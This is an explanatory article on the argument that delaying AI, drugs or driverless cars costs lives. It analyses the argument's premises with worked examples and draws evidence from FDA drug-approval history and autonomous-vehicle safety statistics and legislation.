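# Saving lives as an argument for faster AI and lighter safety rules

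## How the argument from lives lost to delay works

A life-saving appeal is the argument that a technology will prevent deaths, so governments and companies should drop, weaken or postpone any measure that slows it. In debates about artificial intelligence, people usually make this argument against safety measures, which are tests, rules, limits, reviews or pauses meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Critics of drug regulation developed this form of argument decades ago. Others have since applied it to driverless cars, medical software, military systems, general AI laws and, in 2026, how fast the most capable AI models should advance.

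An early, short version of the argument appears in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), the record of a hearing on drug regulation. The drug makers' trade association told the senators that a one-year delay in polio vaccines or blood-pressure drugs would probably have caused more deaths than all the accidental effects of experimental drugs in the United States over a century.

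The appeal has political force partly because it is itself a claim about safety, so "safety first" does not answer it. Anyone who defends a rule because it protects people also has to account for those who die during the delay it causes. Sometimes those people can make the case themselves, and few officials would want to answer them in public. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information*, a cancer patient objects that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats "my certain death from cancer" as less harmful than an informed gamble on an unproven drug.

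### The premises and what each one needs

Written out for AI, the argument runs:

1. An AI system will prevent a certain number of deaths a year.
2. A safety measure delays this by a certain time.
3. The measure itself prevents fewer deaths than the delay costs.
4. So the measure should go.

The argument counts the deaths that occur because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. In the simplest case, this total is the number of deaths the technology prevents each year, from the first premise, multiplied by the length of the delay, from the second. If a system that prevents 1,000 deaths a year arrives six months late, 500 people die whom it could have saved. Slow uptake does not change the total much if the delay pushes back the whole curve of adoption, but it spreads the deaths over the years in which use is growing.

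The first premise requires evidence about deaths, but developers usually have evidence about a surrogate measure, a quantity that is easier to observe, such as diagnostic accuracy. A program that reads scans more accurately saves a life only if a doctor acts on the result, the treatment works, and the doctor would otherwise have missed the disease. Any estimate of lives saved must also subtract the deaths the system causes. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) give a formula for this in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, a paper on drug approval. If a patient survives with probability *s* without a drug, and the drug's benefits add *i* to that probability while its side effects subtract *r*, the chance of survival with the drug is *s* + *i* − *r*. Even a drug with a large *i* lowers the chance of survival if *r* is larger.

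The second premise concerns only the delay that the measure itself causes. A six-month review adds no delay if hospitals need those six months to install the equipment anyway. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence here, as a dispute at the 1974 hearing illustrates. Critics blamed a fall in the number of new drugs on a 1962 law that required drug makers to prove that their products worked. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, answered that the fall had begun in the late 1950s and had also occurred in England, France and Germany. A law can still lengthen a delay that has other causes, but finding out how much it added takes separate work.

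The third premise is the hardest to establish, because the deaths a measure prevents can't be observed. Estimating them requires judging how likely the system is to do harm, how much harm it would do, how long the harm would last, and whether courts, insurers or existing regulators would have stopped it anyway. Counting the products that a regulator rejects is a poor substitute, because it misses those dropped before their makers apply for approval. J. Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, told the senators that the agency seldom refused a drug permanently at the final stage, because unsafe or useless drugs generally failed in earlier trials and their makers never applied.

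Even if all three premises are true, they don't by themselves justify abolishing the measure. If a faster or narrower version would prevent nearly as many deaths as abolishing it would, the premises support changing the measure instead. One such alternative is staged deployment, in which a developer expands access to a system, or reduces supervision of it, in steps as evidence accumulates.

### Two errors and unequal blame

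A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a beneficial one. (Most writers on drug regulation call wrongful approval a "type I" error, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it "type II".) Both errors can kill people, and the life-saving argument depends on taking wrongful delay as seriously as wrongful approval.

Regulators have an incentive to guard more against wrongful approval than against wrongful delay. The victims of delay are mostly statistical lives, meaning that their deaths can be counted in a population but not tied to named people. If a tool would have cut deaths from a disease by a tenth, nobody can say which of the dead it would have saved. The victims of wrongful approval are more often identifiable people with medical records and lawyers. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Alex Tabarrok writes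 that newspapers report the deaths from a bad drug as the FDA's failure, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". A Hoover Institution article finds the same "marked asymmetry" and cites a former FDA commissioner, Donald Kennedy, for the view that individual officials are not wholly at fault for following the incentives they face.

The two errors also differ in how noticeable they are. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay critical of the agency, points out that a bad drug on the market leads to suffering, complaints and lawsuits, which push someone to correct the mistake. When a good drug never reaches the market, no particular event reveals the error, so it can last for years.

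FDA officials have openly favoured caution. Schmidt told the U.S. Senate hearing that in difficult cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". Crout said that nobody in charge wanted "another thalidomide" on their conscience, referring to the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. Viscusi and Zeckhauser express this caution as a weight, *w*, on deaths that a drug causes relative to deaths it prevents. If *w* is 1.5, a patient facing a 10% risk of death from a treatment would want at least a 15% chance that it saves them. If *w* is 1, the value the two economists favour, any chance above 10% is enough.

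But regulators are sometimes blamed for delay too. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, AIDS activists in the late 1980s attacked the FDA for blocking drugs that might save them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser write that the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs two weeks after a large protest in October 1988. When people know they are waiting for a drug and organise, they become identifiable victims rather than statistical ones. Pressure can also come from industry. At the 1974 hearing, Senator Edward Kennedy summarised testimony from eleven current and former FDA employees, who said that superiors questioned their judgment only when they turned a drug down. Schmidt denied any double standard.

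So unequal blame is a reason to suspect excessive caution in an agency that can hold products back, but it cannot show that a given review is too strict, which depends on what is at stake. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best limit on a trial's chance of leading to approval of an ineffective drug, given the burden of each disease. The usual limit is 2.5%. They got 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By their estimates, the usual limit is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

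### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a medical AI tool that has a 1 in 4 chance of working and would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if it does. If a six-month review delays its release, the expected number of deaths from the delay is 1,000 × ½ × ¼ = 125.

Suppose there is also a 1 in 4 chance that the tool causes 1,000 extra deaths a year, and that nobody notices for two years. (In the remaining cases it makes no difference.) Skipping the review would then cause 1,000 × 2 × ¼ = 500 expected deaths, so on balance the review saves an expected 375 lives.

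Changing only the chances can reverse the answer. If the tool has a 90% chance of working and a 1% chance of doing harm, the review leads to 450 expected deaths and skipping it leads to 20, so the argument that skipping the review saves lives is right.

All of this assumes that the review catches the harm. If it might not, the test becomes whether

*c* × *q* × *H* × *t* > *p* × *B* × *d*

where *c* is the chance that the review catches a harmful tool, *q* the chance that the tool is harmful, *H* the deaths it would add each year and *t* the years before anyone notices. On the other side, *p* is the chance that it works, *B* the deaths it would prevent each year and *d* the length of the review in years. With the first set of chances, the review has to catch more than a quarter of harmful tools to pay for itself. With the second set, even a perfect review fails the test.

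Reviews can also reject tools that work. If this one rejected a tenth of working tools, and a working tool would have stayed in use for ten years, that would add nearly 240 expected deaths to the original 125. Under the first set of chances, the review would still prevent more deaths than it caused, but by a much smaller margin.

Hindsight makes it easy to overestimate the chance *p*. Anyone who argues from the polio vaccine has picked a product that worked, which sets *p* at 100%. A regulator reviewing applications does not yet know which products will work.

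The time *t* matters just as much. If someone would notice the harm within three months instead of two years, skipping the review under the first set of chances leads to about 63 expected deaths, half as many as doing the review. Good monitoring after release can therefore partly replace a review before it. Schmidt testified that serious unforeseen reactions to a drug generally show up in its first year or two on the market. He also described an exception, the hormone diethylstilbestrol, which doctors gave to pregnant women in the 1940s and 1950s and which led to cancers in their daughters 15 to 20 years later. Safety tests of the time were unlikely to catch that danger, but a test of effectiveness would have ruled the drug out because it did not work.

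Uncertainty can even be a reason to go ahead when people can learn from use and change course. Viscusi and Zeckhauser compare two treatments over two periods. The first is known to make a patient healthy half the time. The second has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it also works half the time on average. A patient who starts with the second and switches if it fails can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, compared with 1 from the known treatment. The gain in this case comes entirely from being able to switch, so it disappears if the patient cannot tell that the treatment has failed. The unknown treatment is still better in a second version, where a failure kills the patient and anyone who survives both periods lives through a third for certain. It gives an expected 1.17 periods of life, compared with 1 from the known treatment, because a patient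 who survives the first period is probably on a good treatment and has a two-thirds chance of surviving the next.

### Three uses of the appeal

The narrowest use of the appeal is to get a finished product deployed sooner. The premises are easiest to fill in here because researchers can test the product and measure how long the review takes, and a regulator can usually withdraw the product if it turns out to be harmful. The numbers may still be uncertain, but they are about the product itself.

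The argument is also used more broadly, to support looser rules for a whole field. *Counterpoint*, one side of a debate on AI regulation in Communications of the ACM, starts with a delayed ulcer drug and moves to driverless cars, citing a model in which a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional road deaths. It then recommends "permissionless innovation" for most AI, which means letting developers proceed and stepping in only after something goes wrong. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), similarly goes from the crash record of driverless cars to the European Union's AI Act, and warns that delaying such improvements "will cost lives". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto calls slowing AI "a form of murder", also argues about AI in general.

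A general rule covers many products, and evidence about the best of them does not carry over to the rest. The *Counterpoint* article's own examples of useful AI include a program that sorts restaurant photographs, and delaying that program would not cause any deaths. Williamson's argument that existing law already covers dangerous uses is stronger than the crash figures. For example, new drugs must pass clinical trials however their makers discovered them. If existing law covers dangerous uses across the field, extra AI rules prevent few deaths and the third premise becomes much easier to defend. Showing this requires going through the uses that the new rules cover to find what existing law misses.

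The most ambitious use of the argument is to support faster development of more capable AI. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might contribute to treatments for many diseases at once, so its benefit could be far larger than that of any single product. But a model saves lives only through the drugs and other products that people make with it. Delaying the model by six months delays a drug by six months only if the missing model is the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is clinical trials or factories, fewer lives are lost to the delay.

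Advanced AI also changes the harm side of the calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, contrasts ordinary products, where safety testing mainly delays launch, with advanced AI, where testing helps determine whether the result is valuable or ruinous. In the worked example, a harmful tool killed 1,000 people a year until someone noticed and withdrew it. An irreversible disaster would not end when the system was withdrawn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has nonetheless tried to calculate how much risk would be worth taking for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

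The case for delay also depends on an unknown, which is how productive safety research will be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast frontier models gain capability, and concludes that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. The case for a review likewise assumes that the extra time brings protection, but there the review is assumed to catch the harm, whereas nobody knows how much the research will achieve. If it achieves little, a pause loses whatever lives the faster system would have saved and provides almost no protection in return.

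## Drug approval: deaths from approving too late or too early

Economists first tried to quantify the harm from delay by studying drug regulation, which still has the best evidence on the harms of approving too late and too early. Much of the early work concerns the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed in 1962 after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States.

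### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, marketed as an unusually safe sedative, and reached more than 40 countries before doctors linked it to severe birth defects. In the United States, a 1938 law required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it if the agency did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, kept objecting that the company had not tested thalidomide properly, and the drug never went on sale there.

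The episode alarmed Americans anyway. The political scientist David Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. About 1,200 American doctors had received over 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way, and women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies.

The 1962 law, the Kefauver-Harris amendments, made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over human trials and kept every new drug off the market until the agency explicitly approved it. *Deadly Overcaution*, Sam Kazman's article from around 1990 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this ironic, since thalidomide was a failure of safety and the old law had kept it off the market. This is a fair criticism of the effectiveness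 rule, but the new controls on human trials addressed the gap in the old law that had let thalidomide reach American patients.

Approval became much slower. By Kazman's figures, the average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty months in 1967.

### Peltzman and the "drug lag"

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, examined what consumers had gained from the law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall the law had caused, Peltzman modelled the number of new drugs using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed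 the whole fall to the law. Fifteen yearly observations are few for such a projection, although the model tracked the ups and downs of the 1950s well.

Losing 25 drugs a year matters only if some of them would have worked. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors found out. It hardly dropped in the first four years after launch, so he concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs. In Seidman's summary of the results, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on such drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost innovation and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

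None of these figures measures deaths. Peltzman left safety to a longer study, in which he compared the harm from an occasional thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. According to Seidman, Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary treatment, though he suspected that people would be better off accepting more risk to get new drugs sooner. His work therefore supports the claim that the law reduced innovation much better than it supports any particular death toll.

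The pharmacologist William Wardell came closer to counting lives by looking at actual drugs. He compared the United States with Britain, where approval was easier, and found what critics called a "drug lag". Of 98 drugs that became available in only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, 77 appeared in Britain. Kazman cites a later comparison showing that the lag continued. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States from 1977 to 1987, 114 were already on sale in Britain, and had been for more than five years on average. The two countries later withdrew similar numbers of drugs for safety reasons, which suggests that the wait gave Americans little protection.

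Wardell wrote in 1978 that proper use of practolol, one of a group of heart drugs called beta-blockers, could be saving 10,000 American lives a year, with side effects that were trivial by comparison. By then practolol had damaged some British patients' eyesight, and its maker had withdrawn it from general use. Wardell could still be right, since saving thousands of lives may justify blindness in a few patients, and other beta-blockers didn't have this problem. But his figure assumed that doctors would use the drug properly, and nobody knew how to do that until it had harmed British patients.

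At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials argued that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law, and the agency's commissioner repeated the argument a year later. Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier decline. He also had a comparison with Britain, in which the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The officials' better argument was that the number of *important* new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years, which would mean the law had mainly reduced the number of minor ones. Peltzman replied that the FDA's judgments of importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant fall.

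Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, did not accept that doctors' purchases showed whether a drug worked, because doctors often prescribed badly. Peltzman had also checked his results against expert ratings of drugs and reached the same conclusion. The objection is still serious, because Peltzman's estimate of waste depends on doctors learning from experience, and Seidman points out that doctors generally learn little from experience unless they run large controlled experiments.

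FDA officials had told Nelson that no treatable condition was treated worse in America than elsewhere, but in 1974 Crout, the head of the agency's Bureau of Drugs, withdrew that statement and called any lag in important drugs an "inevitable result" of the legal standards. The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, in part because one suspicious official could block them. By the mid-1970s the lag was well established, but its net effect on deaths remained uncertain.

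### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to shorten the wait without lowering the standard of proof. Drug companies pay fees, which the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the agency commits to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under this law and its first renewal was worth 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It also estimated that drugs that companies submitted in the same period and later withdrew for safety reasons led to a loss of at most 56,000 life-years, or 40% of the lowest estimate of the gain.

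This is probably the best evidence for speed, but the estimates of gain and loss measure different things. The economists estimated the combined gain to patients and drug companies at $14–31 billion, then converted it to life-years at $100,000 each. So the gain includes company profits and the value of drugs that relieve symptoms without extending life. The loss is an estimate of actual harm. They call it an extreme upper bound, and it probably is one for the withdrawn drugs, some of which would have passed a slower review too, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

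By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *How a New Policy Led to Seven Deadly Drugs* (2000) reported that companies had withdrawn seven drugs approved since 1993 after deaths and other severe side effects. Showing that faster approval was to blame would require comparing the share of drugs withdrawn in this period with the share in earlier years.

The fee law is also a good example of changing a safety measure instead of dropping it. Reviews ended sooner mainly because more people worked on them.

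### Surrogate measures and the CAST trial

The AIDS epidemic led to a bigger change, this time in the evidence the FDA required. The FDA had already reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days, but most of the wait for a new drug comes before the review, while companies run trials. According to *Modern Clinical Trials*, the epidemic made it clear that dying patients could not wait for conventional trials. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions.

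A company can get accelerated approval for a drug based on a surrogate measure. A cancer trial, for instance, may count how many patients' tumours shrink, which takes months, instead of measuring how long patients live, which can take years. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, which concerns Alzheimer's drugs, describes the FDA's two standards for such measures. Full approval requires a measure known to predict benefit to patients, while accelerated approval requires only one that is "reasonably likely" to do so, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial.

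People already disagreed about how far to trust surrogates. In 1987 an FDA advisory committee declined to recommend TPA, a drug that dissolves the blood clots behind heart attacks, because it wanted evidence that patients lived longer. Kazman quotes an editorial in the journal *Science* that objected to still requiring this evidence for a clot-dissolving drug. The FDA approved TPA later that year.

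The results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, came two years later. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm, and those with more extra beats are more likely to die. Several drugs suppress these beats, including flecainide, which the FDA had approved in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. Suppressing the extra beats after a heart attack therefore seemed likely to save lives.

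*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes how the trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers gave 755 patients flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended, but 63 of the patients taking them had died, compared with 26 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the researchers later tested a third drug, ethmozine, and stopped that trial too because more patients were dying on it.

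A surrogate can fail like this because a drug can have more than one effect. These drugs removed extra beats but also made some damaged hearts more prone to fatal rhythms, and the surrogate measured only the first effect. Individual doctors could not have noticed the second, because when a patient dies suddenly after a heart attack, the heart attack seems to be the cause. Doctors needed a randomised comparison to learn that the treatment was killing people, which is also the weakness in Peltzman's assumption that they would find out for themselves.

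Philosophers of medicine disagree about what other lessons to draw from CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts the usual reading, that trial statistics should outrank reasoning about mechanisms, with Bennett Holman's view that the companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence. Doctors may also have been too cautious in response to the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly applied its result to patients with quite different heart conditions.

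### What happened after accelerated approval

Cancer drugs make up most accelerated approvals, and researchers have now followed enough of them to see how often later trials confirmed a benefit. Ian Liu and colleagues looked at 46 approved uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. HealthDay's *AACR* (2024) reports that 63% of them had gone on to regular approval, but according to the cancer news site OncLive, only 43% had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered thirty years of approvals. For 34 of 102 uses that the FDA had converted to regular approval, the drug had lengthened survival in the confirmatory trial. Only 35 of the trials had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

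So the FDA often gives final approval on a surrogate too. The remaining drugs may still be useful. Some trials had not run long enough to show a difference in survival. Of the confirmed uses that Tibau and colleagues could score, they rated 47% as highly beneficial on a European scale that also counts delays in a cancer's growth.

A more direct test of the life-saving argument is how much longer patients lived because they got the drugs early. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated this for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. They combined survival data from trials with records of how many patients took each drug before its regular approval or withdrawal. They estimated that 178,708 patients took drugs for 90 uses with accelerated approval, and gained 76,164 life-years by the end of 2022. The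 average gain was about five months per patient, which is large for a cancer treatment.

Few patients gained the average amount, though. Three of the 90 approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Fewer than half the patients took a drug shown in trials to extend life, and for four uses the drug appears to have shortened it. Where no survival data existed, the researchers assumed no gain, so the total may be too low. Early access also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year, and some of that money might have done more good elsewhere.

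Defenders of accelerated approval can fairly reply that nobody could have picked the three winners in advance, so the only way to get them early was to let many others through. They also have evidence from ordinary practice. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better outcomes for most of the accelerated drugs it studied than for existing treatments. Three of the four authors work for the drug company Genentech, and comparisons outside randomised trials can mislead if healthier patients get the newer drug. But for rare cancers, where large trials are hard to run, such data may be the best available.

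Hardly anyone in this debate wants to abolish early access. Critics mostly want the confirmatory trials done on time. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs that lengthened survival reached regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the rest, so a long wait for confirmation is a warning sign. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes Liu welcoming faster withdrawals because they shorten the time that ineffective drugs stay on sale. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Safety also needs follow-up. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* cites earlier research in which drugs from the faster pathways more often needed new warnings or other safety action later.

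### The misoprostol figure

Writers on AI tend to cite a single number from this literature. For example, the *Counterpoint* essay in Communications of the ACM says the FDA's "dithering" over misoprostol, an ulcer drug, in the early 1980s caused up to 15,000 deaths.

The figure goes back at least to Kazman's article. Misoprostol prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. Kazman took the FDA's estimate that such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, a report that the drug was 94% effective, and the nine and a half months that the FDA spent on its review:

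0.94 × 10,000 × 9.5/12 ≈ 7,400

0.94 × 20,000 × 9.5/12 ≈ 14,900

He gave the result as 8,000 to 15,000 lives that the drug "potentially could have saved", and called it "a fair starting point".

The length of the delay is the most reliable part of Kazman's estimate, because he counted only the time the FDA had the application. He admitted that few patients would have taken the drug in its first months, but correctly answered that the review had delayed the whole curve of adoption. The total is still unreliable, because it also assumes that everyone at risk would eventually take misoprostol. Diarrhoea, stomach pain and the need for several doses a day limit the drug's use. If one in ten of those at risk took it, the range would fall to roughly 740 to 1,500.

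The 94% is a reduction in ulcers, used as a surrogate for a reduction in deaths. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the FDA's advisers relied on two trials with 420 arthritis patients in total, which the researchers stopped after three months because the difference in ulcers was already clear. Those trials were too small to show a difference in deaths, and most ulcers that doctors find by looking into the stomach are not fatal. *Misoprostol Reduces Serious Gastrointestinal Complications in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Silverstein et al., 1995) reports a later six-month trial of 8,843 patients, in which those taking the drug had 40% fewer serious complications, such as bleeding. Using 40% instead of 94% lowers Kazman's range to about 3,200 to 6,300, even if everyone at risk takes the drug.

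The AI essay presents the top of Kazman's range as the estimate and omits his caveats. It also gets the date wrong, since the FDA approved misoprostol in December 1988 and no country had it on sale before 1985. "Dithering" is an odd word for a review that took less than a third of the average time. Kazman counts deaths over the whole review against the FDA, so his figure estimates the deaths caused by having any review at all. It doesn't show how many deaths a quicker review would have prevented.

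Kazman's example of streptokinase, another clot-dissolving drug, was stronger, and AI writers could have used it. The drug reduced hospital deaths after a heart attack by 18%. About 700,000 Americans a year went to hospital with a heart attack and 9% of them died there, so the drug could have saved some 11,000 a year, or 22,000 over a two-year review. This estimate also assumes that every patient gets the drug, but it is based on a measured effect on deaths.

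### From drugs to AI

All of this applies directly to drugs that AI helps discover. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed speeding up their approval.

Of the lessons from drug approval, the one about surrogates applies best to AI systems. Developers usually report accuracy on a test, but a good test result may not mean that a system saves lives, just as the CAST drugs' success on a surrogate measure did not mean that they did. The cancer results suggest asking which products account for most of the lives saved, because a claim about the average benefit of a whole field may rest on two or three products. Conditional release also carries over to AI, provided that someone enforces the follow-up.

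The FDA's record of overcaution applies less well to AI. Every new drug needs the FDA's permission, but no American authority reviews and approves each new AI system, according to the ACM essay itself. A rule that makes developers disclose test results, for example, may not delay AI at all, in which case there are no deaths from delay to weigh against it.

A drug also remains the same compound after its trial, whereas developers keep updating AI systems and users find new purposes for them. Rules for medical software already have to deal with this problem. A drug has a defined group of patients, so Kazman could at least look up how many people died of painkiller ulcers each year. A general-purpose model has no such group, so nobody can say whose deaths to count.

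Finally, most of a drug's risk falls on the person who takes it. Kazman's own proposal depends on this. He would let the FDA go on judging drugs but allow doctors to prescribe unapproved ones, clearly labelled, to patients willing to take the chance. Thalidomide was an exception, since the children it harmed had no say. Many uses of AI also put people at risk without their consent, such as pedestrians who share the street with an untested driverless car.

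## Self-driving cars: how safe is safe enough to deploy

In AI, the best evidence for the argument that moving faster saves lives comes from driverless cars. Crashes are common, police record most of the serious ones, and driverless-car companies must report theirs to a federal regulator, so researchers can compare the crash rates per mile of robotaxis and human drivers. But people were making this argument long before the evidence existed.

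### The cost of waiting and the 94% figure

In October 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told reporters that if a negative article put people off using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people". Tesla's cars were not autonomous at the time, because Autopilot steered and braked but relied on a human driver to watch the road. A Tesla owner had died that May when neither the driver nor Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the highway. A negative article might have saved lives if it stopped drivers from trusting Autopilot too much.

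Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, put the point more carefully. In a speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, he noted that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

Advocates of self-driving cars often cite the statistic, reported in Fortune (2016) for instance, that human error causes 94% of car crashes. This seems to imply that cars without human drivers could prevent nearly all of them. The number comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, investigators picked one "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events leading to it, and in 94% of cases they assigned that reason to a driver. In NHTSA's 2015 summary of the survey, Santokh Singh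 warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash. For example, if a driver misjudges a badly designed junction and crashes, the critical reason is the driver's error, even if a better junction would have prevented the crash.

Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, called the statistic misleading in 2022. She argued that blaming drivers for nearly everything relieves carmakers, road designers and regulators of their share of responsibility.

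The figure also doesn't show how many of those errors a computer would avoid. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed the same survey and found that only about a third of the crashes happened because a driver failed to notice a hazard or was drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated. Many of the rest involved choices such as driving too fast, which a driverless car avoids only if its maker puts safety ahead of speed. Some makers evidently can do this, but establishing it requires crash data, which the 94% figure can't replace.

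### The appeal in Congress

Supporters of autonomous vehicles still use the same reasoning. In February 2026 Representative Gus Bilirakis praised the vehicles as "a tool to save lives by reducing human error", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Tesla said the bill under discussion "will save American lives", according to Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California*.

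That bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would create national safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and let companies build cars without steering wheels. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* gives September 2027 as the deadline for the standards. Because the bill would add some safety measures and remove others, its effect on deaths depends on how good the new standards are.

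A House subcommittee passed the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, but predicted that the parties would eventually agree. They had not agreed by June, but *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the committee's leaders still hoped to attach the bill to the next big highway law.

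Legislation on driverless trucks has got further. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve its part of the highway bill, which included a federal framework for trucks. Manufacturers would have to present a "safety case", a documented argument that the truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one. But Congress did not pass the bill in time. Wilson (2026), in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, explains that Congress instead extended the existing law until 11 December 2026, which postponed the hard questions about money until after the midterm elections.

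Meanwhile, the government has been changing the rules under existing powers. In June 2026, Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported a proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. In September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented a national strategy, citing the promise of "reducing roadway fatalities". According to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the strategy would cut red tape but also set the first federal standards for how competently an automated car must drive.

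### How many miles it takes to prove safety

The obvious way to test a driverless car's safety is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the car would have to be driven.

American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death on any one mile was *F* = 0.0000000109. If each mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

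(1 − *F*)ⁿ

Suppose a company's cars complete *n* miles with no deaths. To be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, we want this result to be unlikely, with a chance of no more than 5%, if the cars are really only as safe as humans. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, so if self-driving cars caused none over that distance, luck alone would start to look like an unlikely explanation. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it. If they caused a single death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

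Measuring a modest improvement takes far longer. For a company to have an 80% chance of showing, at the same 95% confidence, that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, a standard approximation for the distance is

*n* ≈ 6.2 × *A* / (*F* − *A*)²

where *A* is the cars' true death rate per mile. If they are 20% safer than humans, this comes to about 11 billion miles. If they are 10% safer, it is about 51 billion.

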